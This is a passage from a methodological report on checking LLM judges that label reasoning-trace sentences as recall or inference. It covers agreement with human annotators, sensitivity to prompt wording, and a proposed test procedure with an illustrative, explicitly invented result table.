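A judge that sees one sentence at a time, like the one Jin and colleagues used, cannot apply the new-information test because it cannot distinguish a new figure from a repeated one. Rewriting the sentence to stand alone only helps clarify what its pronouns and names refer to, and it doesn't always succeed. Jacovi and colleagues used a model to replace pronouns with names before looking for evidence, but it left "Brown" in one step unchanged instead of specifying the basketball player Jaylen Brown. Even a perfect rewrite would not show whether the same information appeared in an earlier step.

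The question and the preceding steps are enough to decide whether a step is new, but many judges also receive the later steps. Jacovi and colleagues' prompt for labelling step types, for example, contains the question, the full answer and the step. Later text can clear up an ambiguous sentence, but it can also mislead. If a model states a result from memory and derives it twenty sentences later as a check, a judge given the derivation may label the original statement as inference.

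The main argument for showing the judge everything at once is that it has less text to read. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied have 144 sentences on average, and if a single call labels them all, the judge reads each sentence once. One call per sentence, with all the preceding sentences included, takes 144 × 145/2 = 10,440 sentence readings. Repeating the whole trace in every call takes 20,736. A compromise is to label ten sentences per call and include everything before them, which takes about 1,200 readings and shows the judge at most nine sentences beyond the one it is labeling.

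### A model codebook

The following codebook is closest to the question used in REVEAL, but adds a fourth label for sentences that neither recall a fact nor make an inference. It is untested, and a trial on a few dozen steps would probably turn up cases it doesn't cover.

Split the trace into numbered sentences before anyone labels it. For each sentence, people and judge read the question, the earlier sentences and the sentence itself. They then answer two questions:

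- Does the sentence state a fact, formula or definition that neither the question nor an earlier sentence contains, and that does not follow from them?
- Does it derive something from the question, from earlier sentences or from a fact that it has just stated?

| Label | States a new fact | Derives something | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | yes | no | "Texas has 39.53m people." |
| Inference | no | yes | "Thus Texas has more people." |
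| Mixed | yes | yes | "The area is πr², so with r = 5 it is 25π." |
| Other | no | no | "The circle has a radius of 5 cm." |

Where the answer is unclear, these rules apply:

1. Ignore whether the claim is true. A false claim stated as fact is recall.
2. Ignore signal words. "So" does not make a sentence an inference, and "remember" does not make it recall.
3. Label repetition as other, even if the original sentence was recall. This includes a final answer that only repeats a conclusion.
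4. Count common sense as recall if the sentence states it. If a conclusion merely relies on it, label the sentence inference.
5. If a result appears without working, ask whether a reader could get it from the earlier text in one simple move. If so, it is inference. If not, as with the sum of 5,050, it is recall.
6. Use mixed only if the sentence could be cut into two parts, one of which would be recall and the other inference.
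7. Report mixed steps separately. If an analysis needs two classes, run it once with the mixed steps as recall and once with them as inference.

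## Checking the judge against human labels

Checking whether a judge applies a codebook's labeling rules as people would requires human labels for the same steps. At least five studies compare a judge with people, either on steps or on the links between them. Only the oldest tests a scheme close to recall and inference alone. The other four use larger schemes, so their scores also reflect mistakes unrelated to recall, such as labeling a plan as a conclusion.

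### REVEAL and the models of 2023

Jacovi and colleagues selected and trained REVEAL's 13 annotators over three pilot rounds. They then had four language models do the same task as the annotators, labelling each of the 3,360 steps in the main set as attribution, logic or both. Each prompt contained eight worked examples, and they averaged the results over five such prompts.

No model did well. Macro-F1, out of 100, was 64.1 for PaLM-2-L, 52.3 for GPT-3, 51.2 for Flan-PaLM-540B and 27.3 for Flan-UL2-20B. A judge that answered "attribution" every time would score 24.7, only 2.6 points below Flan-UL2-20B.

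The other three scores are harder to interpret because the "both" class contains only about 1% of the steps, or roughly 34, but makes up a third of macro-F1. A judge that sorted every attribution and logic step correctly but never answered "both" would score just under 67. A judge that does use the label might not score much higher. Suppose it finds 17 of the 34 mixed steps and also labels 100 of the other 3,326 steps "both". Its F1 for that class is 34/(34 + 117) = 0.23, although it has mislabelled only 3% of the other steps. The prompts may have encouraged overuse of "both", because Jacovi and colleagues balanced their worked examples by class. About one example in three showed a mixed step, compared with about one step in a hundred in the data.

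The next table shows the average F1 on attribution and logic that each published score implies, for three guesses at the F1 on "both":

| | Published macro-F1 | If "both" is 0 | If "both" is 20 | If "both" is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2-L | 64.1 | 96 | 86 | 76 |
| GPT-3 | 52.3 | 78 | 68 | 58 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 51.2 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 27.3 | 41 | 31 | 21 |

Jacovi and colleagues break down results by class only for their other tasks, so we can't tell whether PaLM-2-L was excellent or fairly mediocre at telling attribution from logic. The breakdown matters on those other tasks. When GPT-3 judged whether logic steps were correct, for example, its macro-F1 of 59.4 was the average of 86.7 on correct steps and 32.2 on incorrect ones.

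It is also unclear how well people agreed on step type. The paper reports Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that works with any number of labellers, as 0.49 for attribution steps and 0.46 for logic steps. These values appear to measure agreement on the verdicts annotators gave after choosing a type, namely whether the evidence supports an attribution step and whether a logic step is correct. That leaves no figure for human agreement on step type to compare with the 64.1.

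All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The later checks are more encouraging.

### GPT-5 on eight operations

In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, a study of models' internal activity, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 split traces on mathematics and science problems into spans and give each span one of eight labels. One label is recall, which means retrieving a relevant formula, definition or rule. Inference in the sense used here covers three others: deduction, algebraic manipulation and arithmetic computation.

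Seven people, three of them authors, checked 84 spans, with three people labelling each. They saw the problem, the span and some surrounding text, and were told to label the span's main function and ignore whether the mathematics was right. At least two of the three chose the same label for 81 spans, and GPT-5 matched that majority on 64. Jeong and colleagues count the three spans without a majority as mismatches, which gives 64/84 = 76.2% and a kappa of 0.715. Without those three spans, agreement would be 79.0%.

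With only 84 spans, chance has a lot of room. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ items, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval, with $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For $p = 0.762$ and $n = 84$, the range is about 66% to 84%. GPT-5 would get about a third of the labels wrong at the low end and about a sixth at the high end.

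The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for how Jeong and colleagues chose the sample. They took up to 12 spans for each label, so common and rare labels count about equally. In the traces of Qwen3-8B, one of the models they studied, GPT-5 marked 3,331 spans as arithmetic and 285 as decomposition (splitting a problem into parts). The agreement rate over all spans could therefore be higher or lower than 76.2%, depending on whether GPT-5 makes more errors on common or rare labels.

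For recall/inference labelling, the more important gap is that the published totals do not show which labels GPT-5 confused. If it mostly labelled algebra as arithmetic, most of its mistakes would disappear when the labels are merged into recall and inference, but any cases where it labelled recall as deduction would remain. The sample also leaves out most of the difficult false facts, because Jeong and colleagues kept only traces that reached the correct answer.

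### Which labels the judge confuses

Lee and colleagues do report the common confusions for ReasoningFlow. Four of the authors labelled traces on mathematics, physics and chemistry, two to a trace, without consulting each other. On 1,657 steps their alpha was 0.885, which is very high for eight categories. They then scored five models against the human labels, using the human division into steps:

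| | Average F1 | Alpha with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.865 | 0.820 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.859 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.833 | 0.761 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.811 | 0.749 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.792 | 0.741 |

These scores may be slightly generous. After the independent labelling, the annotators discussed their disagreements and used them to revise the guidelines and the examples in the judge's prompt. The test traces therefore helped to shape the prompt that Lee and colleagues tested on them. They also chose Gemini 3 Flash for the full dataset because it scored best on those same traces, and the winner of such a contest usually owes part of its lead to luck. (With scores of 0.865 and 0.859, the choice between the top two hardly matters.)

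A frequent mistake of Gemini 3.1 Pro was to label Fact steps as Reasoning, so a count of its labels would probably show too little recall. The judge that Jin and colleagues used tended to make the opposite mistake, perhaps because many conclusions also fit its broad definition of factual knowledge. ReasoningFlow's stricter definition of Fact may lead a judge to choose Reasoning in doubtful cases. It would be unwise to assume that judges in general err in the same direction.

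Banfi and colleagues publish a full confusion table, but it covers links between steps rather than individual steps. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, is far smaller than the models above. A link counts as inference if the later step follows directly from the earlier one, and as background if the earlier step supplies knowledge or assumptions that the later one uses. This distinction resembles the one between inference and recall, but it concerns how a step is used, not where its content comes from.

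For 35 of the 95 links in the sample, the judge and the majority vote both gave a label of either inference or background. They agreed on 34 of these, or 97%, with an interval of roughly 85% to 99%. The judge labeled the remaining link inference, while the majority labeled it background. Most of the other 13 disagreements in the sample involved links that one side labeled as unrelated or as a comment on the reasoning. The judge seems to have been less reliable at identifying whether two steps were connected at all than at distinguishing inference from background.

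These results support using small judges, within limits. The judge agreed with the participating author on 86.3% of links and with an outside annotator on 81.1%, while the two people agreed with each other on 84.2%. These comparisons are more informative than the judge's 85.3% match with the majority label, because a Claude model cast one of the three votes. All 95 links come from three traces by one model, so a quirk of one trace could affect dozens of them.

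### Fifteen labels, up to two per step

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report much lower agreement in *MR-ALIGN*. They divided traces on factual questions into short passages and gave each passage one or two of 15 labels. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat proposed the labels, and GPT-5 decided the cases where rules could not combine the two proposals. The label closest to recall is "retrieval", which accounts for a quarter of all labels in the training data. Inference is spread over several labels, including "chaining" and "causal reasoning".

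Two doctoral students in computing labelled 775 passages from 100 traces. They chose exactly the same label or pair of labels for 51.3% of the passages. The pipeline's labels exactly matched one student's on 45.8% and the other's on 41.4%.

Wang and colleagues prefer a looser criterion, under which two answers match if one contains the other. The two students then agree on 83.4% of passages, and the pipeline agrees with one student on 88.7% and the other on 78.3%. This criterion hides the distinction between recall and inference, though it is defensible where a second label only adds detail. If one person labels a passage "retrieval" and another labels it "retrieval" and "causal reasoning", the first regards it as pure recall and the second as mixed, but the criterion counts them as agreeing. It also favours people who give single labels, because a single label is contained in more pairs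 of labels. Wang and colleagues note that the student whom the pipeline matched better tended to give single labels.

Their kappas do not solve this problem. Under the looser criterion, the students' kappa is 0.832, almost the same as their raw agreement of 0.834. This implies that chance would produce a match on only about 1% of passages, which is hard to believe when one label makes up a quarter of the total and partial matches count as agreement.

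### Why the scores do not form a ranking

| | What gets a label | Labels | Sample | People with each other | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacovi and colleagues | sentence | 3 | 3,360 | not given for step type | macro-F1 up to 0.64 |
| Jeong and colleagues | span | 8 | 84 | all three agree on 59.5% | 76.2% |
| Lee and colleagues | sentence or part of one | 8 | 1,657 | alpha 0.885 | alpha up to 0.820 |
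| Banfi and colleagues | link between steps | 6 | 95 | 84.2% | 81.1% and 86.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | short passage | 15, one or two at a time | 775 | 51.3% exact | 45.8% and 41.4% exact |

The figures in the last column come from different tasks, samples and measures, so Llama-3.1-8B's better figure does not show that it is a better judge than GPT-5. A judge choosing among 15 labels, with an optional second label, has 120 possible answers, while one choosing among six labels has six. Some judges label passages and others label sentences, and a passage is more likely to do two things at once. Some samples also give rare labels extra weight.

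Comparisons within a row are safer, because the people and the judge labeled the same material. The small judge used by Banfi and colleagues agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The best models in ReasoningFlow fell somewhat short of human agreement, as did the pipeline in *MR-ALIGN* under exact matching. The comparison is less direct for GPT-5, because its published agreement is with the majority label rather than with individual annotators.

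None of the recent checks gives separate detection rates for recall and inference steps under a two-label scheme. There is reason to be optimistic about labeling steps this way with a current model, but anyone doing so still has to check the model's labels against human ones.

### What counts as an error when people disagree

Counting a mismatch as the judge's error assumes that the human label is right. Suppose two people sort steps into recall and inference and agree on 84%. If each step has a right label and the two make mistakes independently, each is wrong on about 9% of steps. A perfect judge would score only about 91% against one of them. A majority vote of three such people removes most careless mistakes, because two of them rarely make a mistake on the same step, and a perfect judge would score about 98% against it.

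A majority vote among three annotators does not fix an unclear rule. If the codebook leaves unclear whether a famous result stated without any working counts as recall, each annotator will vote according to their own reading, and the majority will partly depend on who was asked. A different group might produce a different reference label, and the same answer from the judge would then be counted as correct instead of as an error.

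REVEAL gives some idea of how often each cause of disagreement occurs, though for verdicts on steps rather than step types. Jacovi and colleagues examined 199 attribution steps and 52 logic steps from traces with low agreement. The boundary between two categories contributed to disagreement in 24% of the attribution steps, and the need for specialised knowledge, such as the rules of a sport, contributed in 13%. The most common problem in the logic steps was a calculation or unit conversion that was difficult to check (42%). In 29% of the logic steps, an earlier inference was invalid, and some annotators may have struggled to judge the current step separately. Better instructions would help with category boundaries, and annotators who know the subject would help where specialised knowledge is needed, but more votes would do little for either problem.

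A single percentage would leave out much of what Jeong and colleagues found when they compared GPT-5's labels with those of three people. The three people all agreed on 50 of the 84 spans, split two to one on 31, and had no majority on three. GPT-5 did not match a majority label on 20 spans, including the three that had none. The paper also gives a more lenient score of 67.5 out of 84, which adds half a point whenever GPT-5's label matches a minority vote. The extra 3.5 points mean that at least one person chose GPT-5's label on seven of the 20 spans, and nobody did on the other 13.

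GPT-5 therefore matched between 37 and 50 of the 50 unanimous spans, and the 76.2% agreement rate doesn't show where in that range it falls. At most three of the seven minority matches can fall on the spans without a majority, so at least four fall on the two-against-one spans. That leaves at most 27 two-against-one spans where GPT-5 could have matched the majority, so at least 37 of its 64 matches are on unanimous spans. If the true number is 50, GPT-5 mismatched only on spans that people also disagreed about, and it is about as good a judge as these labels could show. If it is 37, GPT-5 got 13 of the 50 clear cases wrong.

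The same counts allow a fairer comparison between GPT-5 and people. If the three spans without a majority are treated as three-way splits, two randomly chosen annotators of the same span agreed (50 + 31/3)/84, or about 72%, of the time. GPT-5 agreed with a randomly chosen annotator between 68% and 73% of the time. On this small sample, GPT-5 therefore agreed with the annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. This is some reassurance about GPT-5 but less about the categories, because pairs of annotators disagreed more than a quarter of the time, so their labels are not a very firm reference.

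High human agreement can also mislead. In ReasoningFlow, the four annotators who reached an alpha of 0.885 had designed the labeling scheme, and they all used the same division into steps, which one of them had made. Their agreement shows that the scheme's designers can apply it consistently, but people who have only the written guide, as a language model does, might do worse.

### Two checks that flatter the judge

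Comparing judges with each other is a cheaper substitute for human labels. Wang and colleagues had different models label the same 12,294 passages. DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o gave identical labels to 28.5% of them. The two models agreed on 53.8% under the looser criterion, and on 92.2% after the 15 labels were merged into four broad groups. The merged figure can hide disagreements about recall and inference, because one of the broad groups, "knowledge operations", contains both retrieval and causal reasoning. Two judges could disagree about recall and inference on every passage in that group and still reach 100% agreement.

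The figure Wang and colleagues give in their main text, 0.7855, is even weaker evidence. It measures agreement between the full pipeline and DeepSeek-Chat under the looser criterion. DeepSeek-Chat is one of the two models that propose labels to the pipeline, so it and the pipeline were bound to agree on many passages.

Low agreement between two judges can reveal a problem without any human labels. Two judges that match the human labels on shares $a$ and $b$ of the steps must agree with each other on at least $a + b - 1$ of them. If they agree on only 28.5%, then $a + b$ is at most 1.285, so at least one judge matches the human labels on no more than about 64% of steps. High agreement does not show that the judges are accurate, because two judges that agree on 95% of steps may have learned the same mistake.

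The other substitute is to show people the judge's labels and ask them to correct any that are wrong. This is faster than labelling from scratch, but people tend to leave a plausible label alone even if they would have chosen a different one. ReasoningFlow includes both kinds of check. When one person edited the automatic labels on 30 traces, the F1 between the original and edited labels was 0.909. The best model reached 0.865 against labels people made from scratch. The gap was much larger for the links between steps, where F1 was 0.869 against the edited labels and 0.646 against those made from scratch.

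The two checks used different traces, so the method may not account for the whole gap. Lee and colleagues call the edited version a test of whether labels are acceptable, and expect that labelling from scratch would give lower agreement. Their description is sensible, because finding a label acceptable is a lower standard than choosing the same label independently. The difference is greatest where several labels are defensible, as they often are for recall and inference.

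### A procedure for checking a judge

The following procedure avoids most of these problems at a moderate cost.

1. **Settle the wording first.** Try the codebook and the prompt on a few dozen steps, revise both, and then freeze them. Set these steps aside, because a judge will usually do better on the examples that shaped its prompt. If the plan is to choose between several judges, choose on one set of steps and report the score on another.

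2. **Sample by class, from many traces.** A random sample of algebra steps may contain hardly any recall. Run the judge on everything, then draw a fixed number of steps from each class it assigned, such as 100 it called recall and 100 it called inference. For a share near 80%, 100 steps give an uncertainty of about 8 percentage points either way, and 400 steps give about 4. Take only a few steps from any one trace, since neighbouring steps tend to share the same difficulties.

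3. **Have at least two people label every step blind.** They should see the same text as the judge, but not its labels or each other's. A third person, equally blind, labels the steps on which they differ. The students in the *MR-ALIGN* study needed between 40 and 60 seconds per passage with 15 labels to choose from. At 50 seconds, two people labelling 200 steps would need under six hours of work in total. At least one of them should have had no part in writing the codebook.

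4. **Publish the full confusion table, with mixed steps in their own row and column.** Readers can work out any other measure from it. Give the agreement between the people on the same steps, and show the judge's results separately for steps on which the first two people agreed.

5. **Weight the sample back before reporting detection rates.** Suppose the judge labels 10,000 steps, calling 1,000 recall and 9,000 inference, and people check 100 of each. They confirm 90 of the recall labels and 95 of the inference labels, and they assign the rest to the opposite class. Within the sample, the judge found 90 of 95 recall steps, a detection rate of 95%. Over the whole set it found about 900 recall steps and missed 5% of 9,000, or 450. The real detection rate is 900/1,350, or 67%.

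The last point applies to published tables too. Banfi and colleagues note that they used the judge's own labels to choose their sample. Their judge found all 18 links that the majority called inference, but that 100% applies only to the sample. The judge could have missed many such links in the three full traces, where most of the possible pairs of steps may have no link.

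## Testing whether the labels survive a change of prompt

Comparing the judge's labels with human labels tests the judge under a single prompt. Another researcher could word the same codebook differently and get different labels, so the measured share of recall would partly depend on who wrote the prompt. A search found no tests of this for recall/inference labels or for similar sentence labels, such as the eight functions of Bogdan and colleagues. For REVEAL, Jacovi and colleagues averaged their judges' scores over five prompts, but an average does not show how many labels changed between prompts. The evidence below comes from other judging and labelling tasks, and applying it to recall and inference takes some guesswork.

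### Repeat agreement and wording agreement

A judge can change its label even when the prompt stays the same. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model should always choose the most likely word, but small differences in how the servers do the arithmetic can still change an answer. Repeat agreement is the share of steps that get the same label when the judge gets the same prompt twice. Wording agreement is the share that get the same label under two prompts that ask the same thing in different words.

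A wording agreement of 90% could mean that the phrasing matters, or that the judge disagrees with itself on 10% of steps whatever the phrasing. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separate the two by subtraction:

$$\Delta = \text{wording agreement} - \text{repeat agreement}.$$

If the judge's labels match on 98% of steps when the same prompt is repeated and on 90% when the prompt is reworded, then rewording lowers agreement by 8 points (Δ = −8). Neither percentage depends on whether the labels are correct, so a judge that makes the same mistakes under both wordings gets a perfect score.

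JudgeSense has 880 human-labeled items across four tasks. Each of 25 judges from eight developers received each item four times, twice with one wording and twice with another. For example, one factuality prompt uses the words "factually correct" where another uses "accurate", and both require a yes-or-no answer. All but one judge ran at temperature zero.

| Task | Possible answers | Average loss from rewording |
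|---|---|---|
| Is this statement true? | yes, no | 5.7 points |
| How coherent is this summary? | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Which passage is more relevant? | A, B | 3.4 points |
| Which response is better? | A, B | 4.5 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat 2 points as the smallest loss that matters in practice. Once they account for the tendency of models from one developer to behave alike, only the losses on truth and coherence clearly exceed 2 points.

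Much of the loss on coherence comes from having five possible answers. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. By analogy, a scheme with eight sentence functions will probably look less stable than one with two labels, and some of its flips will disappear when the labels are merged. Some changes can also go undetected with two labels, because the judge's confidence in a label can drop sharply without changing the label.

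The judges differ a lot. These are some of the results for the true/false task:

| Judge | Wording agreement | Repeat agreement | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.0% | 99.2% | 1.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.2% | 99.0% | 3.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4% | 99.8% | 11.4 points |
| Mistral Small | 81.6% | 93.0% | 11.4 points |
| Magistral Small | 80.4% | 94.4% | 14.0 points |

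The median wording agreement across all 25 judges is about 90%. The lowest is 79%, for Qwen3.8 27B, partly because 11% of its answers were malformed and JudgeSense counts those as disagreements. Model size does not predict stability well. Among three Qwen3 models, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 6.0 points on this task, the 14-billion model lost 4.2 and the 32-billion model lost 4.4.

### What carries over to recall and inference

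The true/false task in JudgeSense tests whether a statement is true, but a false statement can still be recall under the codebook. "Texas has 39.53m people" should get a "no" in JudgeSense and "recall" under the codebook. It is therefore only an extrapolation that recall/inference labels would lose a similar amount. They might well lose more, because the prompt has to define the boundary between recall and inference, whereas a statement's truth doesn't depend on the prompt.

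JudgeSense also includes no OpenAI models, although the studies described so far used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 for much of their labelling. It does include Llama 3.1 8B, which Banfi and colleagues used to label links between steps. That model is one of the more sensitive to prompt wording.

JudgeSense also measures only how many answers change, not in which direction. The share of recall labels shows the net direction, but it can hide changes that cancel each other out. Anyone testing a recall/inference judge therefore needs to record both the agreement between wordings and the share of recall labels under each one.

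A study of text annotation is closer to the labelling task, though it uses an older model. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 label tweets, news articles, manifestos and survey answers in 12 different tasks. They ran one prompt 30 times, and then ran paraphrases of it that ranged from close to garbled. Most tasks were stable over repeated runs. On seven of the 12, however, agreement between paraphrases dropped below 0.8 or fluctuated widely while the paraphrases were still fairly close to the original. (The measure is Krippendorff's alpha.)

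Barrie and colleagues suggest an alpha of 0.8 as a rough benchmark, not a pass mark. When two labels are equally common, this corresponds to about 90% agreement. On the true/false task in JudgeSense, where half the statements are true, 12 of the 25 judges fall below that level.

### A noisy judge can look insensitive to wording

In the table above, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same wording agreement, but DeepSeek's loss is 2.0 points and Llama's is 11.4. This difference comes almost entirely from repeat agreement. DeepSeek's labels differ on 9% of items even when the prompt is unchanged, so its loss is measured from a lower baseline.

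The arithmetic for a single step shows why. Suppose the judge answers "recall" with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under the other. The expected difference between wording agreement and repeat agreement, with the latter averaged over the two wordings, is

$$\Delta = pq + (1-p)(1-q) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p^2 + (1-p)^2 + q^2 + (1-q)^2\right] = -(p-q)^2.$$

Suppose rewording the prompt reverses the judge's usual label on 10 steps out of 100. If the judge always gives a step the same label under a given wording, then $p = 1$ and $q = 0$ on those steps, and the loss is 10 points. If its labels are noisy, with $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.3$, each of those steps contributes only 0.16 and the loss is 1.6 points, even though the usual label reverses on the same 10 steps.

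Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret a loss when repeat agreement is below 90%, and they leave such results out of their averages. They also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, software that sent the items in batches and did not let them set the temperature. On coherence, wording agreement fell from 79.2% to 56.0% and repeat agreement from 99.8% to 68.4%. The loss from rewording appeared to improve from 20.6 points to 12.4, although the judge had become less consistent across both rewordings and repeats.

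Lowering the temperature makes the judge's answers more repeatable, but it can also make the wording matter more. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, had Qwen3.6-27B choose between pairs of responses under 48 wordings. Lowering the temperature from one to zero cut the chance that two identical calls would disagree from 35% to under 1%, but their estimate of the disagreement due to wording rose from 1.1% to 5.4%. At temperature one, the judge might lean slightly towards one answer under one wording and slightly towards the other under another. At zero, it gives the preferred answer every time, so the two wordings always produce opposite answers. Overall agreement between wordings still improved, from 57% to 71%, so a low temperature is worth using, but it does not replace a test with several wordings.

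Random label flips across thousands of steps barely change the total from one run to the next, but a change of wording can shift the share of steps labelled recall, and labelling more steps does not reduce that shift. If a judge marks 30% of 10,000 steps as recall, the usual 95% interval is about 0.9 points either way. An equally good prompt might have given 34%, and the interval does not account for that difference. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that intervals which ignore prompt wording and the choice of judge contain the right value less and less often as the sample grows.

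### A rewording can change the question

Disagreement between two prompts suggests the judge is unreliable only if the prompts ask the same thing. In an earlier version of JudgeSense, one prompt asked whether a response contained factual errors, so "no" meant the response was accurate, while in the other prompts "yes" meant accurate. A judge that answered both correctly therefore appeared inconsistent. Every judge had nearly the same flip rate, which suggested that the prompts were at fault rather than the models. A recall/inference test with swapped 0/1 codes will produce the same error if the researcher compares the raw numbers without first converting them to labels.

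A change of meaning is harder to spot. "Does this sentence state a fact?" and "Does this sentence bring in a fact?" look like paraphrases, but a sentence that repeats an earlier population figure gets a yes to the first and a no to the second. The current JudgeSense prompts passed automatic checks on their possible answers and the direction of the question, but no independent reader, human or model, confirmed that the prompts in each pair call for the same judgement. Some of the measured loss could therefore come from real differences in meaning.

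*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared two prompts on ten questions, asking each judge model 20 times per prompt which of two responses was better. The majority verdict was the same under both prompts on eight questions for GPT-4o-mini and on seven for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan calls the prompts semantically equivalent, but the second also gave step-by-step instructions, which may change how a model reaches its verdict. Ten questions also give an imprecise estimate, since the 95% interval for eight out of ten runs from 49% to 94%.

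Yagubyan's larger experiment ran one prompt 50 times on 29 questions. At temperature one, 13% to 14% of the verdicts differed from the majority on average. At temperature zero, with ten runs, 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 7.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's did. The larger experiment also randomized which response came first, so some of its differences may be due to position rather than noise.

Good results over repeated runs don't show whether the labels would survive a reworded prompt. A prompt that works for one judge model also may not suit another. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models with five kinds of judging prompt, mostly on detecting harmful or undesired content, and found that the best kind of prompt depended heavily on the model. A researcher who switches to a newer judge should therefore repeat the wording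 test with it.

### Label order, codes, definitions and examples

Changing only the order in which a prompt lists the labels can change which labels a model assigns. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) reversed and shuffled the 12 categories in a codebook on political violence in Pakistan, and all four models they tested changed some of their labels. The models were small (7 to 12 billion parameters) and the codebook was long (about 2,000 tokens), so a current model with a short prompt and two labels may be much less sensitive to order. Reversing the order is easy, so there is little reason to assume this without testing it.

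Label names can influence a model more than the definitions beside them. Halterman and Keith found that replacing the category names with generic ones such as "LABEL_1" made two of the models do worse. Both models also did badly with an arbitrary exclusion rule, under which a category did not apply if the text mentioned an elephant. This suggests that models may also fail to follow a codebook's tie-breaking rules, such as ignoring the word "so". *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that adding explanations and coding rules to the category names improved macro-F1 in political event coding, but warns that a better score does not necessarily mean the model is following the rules.

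Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, attached each definition to the wrong label name. On news reports about protests, Mistral-7B's labels matched the new definition 11% of the time and the name's original meaning 56% of the time. Labels from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, tested on a smaller sample, matched the new definition 25% of the time and the original meaning 57%.

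The same could happen with "reasoning" or "inference". A judge may apply its own definition of reasoning regardless of the codebook's. Five prompt wordings that all use the word "inference" could then produce matching labels because they share that word. The labels would be stable, but that would not be evidence that the judge is using the codebook.

Numeric codes avoid the bias that a label's name can introduce, but they may introduce their own. Jin and colleagues used a judge that answered 0 for factual knowledge and 1 for reasoning, and it matched the tags more often on memory steps than on reason steps. Either a broad definition of factual knowledge or a tendency to answer 0 in doubtful cases would explain this pattern. Swapping the codes would separate the two explanations, because a tendency to answer 0 would then inflate the count of reasoning instead.

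Any worked examples in the prompt have to change along with the codes. When Mishra and colleagues moved every definition to a different label but left the examples unchanged, Mistral-7B scored an F1 of about 0.02 under the new definitions. With the examples relabelled to match, it scored between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset. If the instructions define 1 as recall while the examples still use 0, the test mainly shows whether the judge follows the instructions or the examples.

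Using examples may also reduce one kind of instability while increasing another. In an exploratory comparison, Feng and colleagues replaced reworded instructions with sets of examples. The estimated effect of changing the prompt fell from 0.0034 to 0.0001, but the effect of response order rose from 0.098 to 0.167. Recall/inference labelling doesn't involve a pair of responses, so the closest equivalent is the order of the labels and of the examples.

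### A test on 200 steps

*Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends paraphrasing the prompt, running each version on a subset of the data and reporting Krippendorff's alpha. The following test applies this method to the recall and inference labels, and also varies the order of the labels and the codes used for them.

1. Draw 200 steps from many traces. Write four rewordings of the original prompt, which makes five wordings in all, and keep the codebook's conditions, the context shown and the answer format the same.
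2. Before running anything, have two people who know the codebook confirm that all five wordings ask the same question.
3. Make two more versions of the original prompt, one with the labels listed in reverse order and one with the codes for recall and inference exchanged. Change the codes in any worked examples too.
4. Run each of the seven prompts twice, with the settings planned for the full job. One run each would not be enough to separate noise from wording.
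5. Convert the codes back to labels and count malformed answers separately.
6. For each prompt, report the repeat agreement, the malformed answers and the share of steps labelled recall. For each changed prompt, also report its agreement with the original, as a percentage and as kappa. Publish the prompts in full.

This test takes 7 × 2 × 200 = 2,800 labels, or about $28 at ReasoningFlow's cost of one cent per step. It needs no human labels, so it can be run before the comparison with human annotators. The annotators can then label the same 200 steps, unless the results lead to a revision of the prompt, in which case they should get new ones.

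Malformed answers are worth checking first. In the study by Barrie and colleagues, labels sorting survey answers by political issue looked unstable, but agreement rose sharply once they removed model answers in the wrong format. The same filter hardly helped on another task, predicting votes from very short voter profiles, because the profiles contained too little information. The next check is agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt. If this is below about 90%, the loss from rewording will look too small, and the researcher should try a lower temperature or another judge before interpreting that loss.

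A person should review the steps whose labels still flip and look for a pattern. Several flips on the same kind of sentence suggest that the codebook needs another rule. A majority vote over several runs helps when the judge usually gives a step the same label, but does little when its labels are split almost evenly. Leaving out the unstable steps would be a mistake, because they probably include many of the mixed steps and borderline cases, and the remaining labels would make the text look more clear-cut than it is.

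### An invented result

Suppose we run this test on a judge with two labels, using steps from a collection where recall and inference are about equally common. Its repeat agreement is 96% under every prompt, and none of its answers are malformed. Agreement with the original prompt is the average over the four ways of pairing a run of that prompt with a run of the changed prompt.

| Prompt | Labelled recall | Agreement with original | Loss |
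|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | | |
| Wording 2 | 50% | 96% | 0 points |
| Wording 3 | 51% | 95% | 1 point |
| Wording 4 | 49% | 95% | 1 point |
| Wording 5 | 60% | 86% | 10 points |
| Labels in reverse order | 51% | 95% | 1 point |
| Codes exchanged | 50% | 96% | 0 points |

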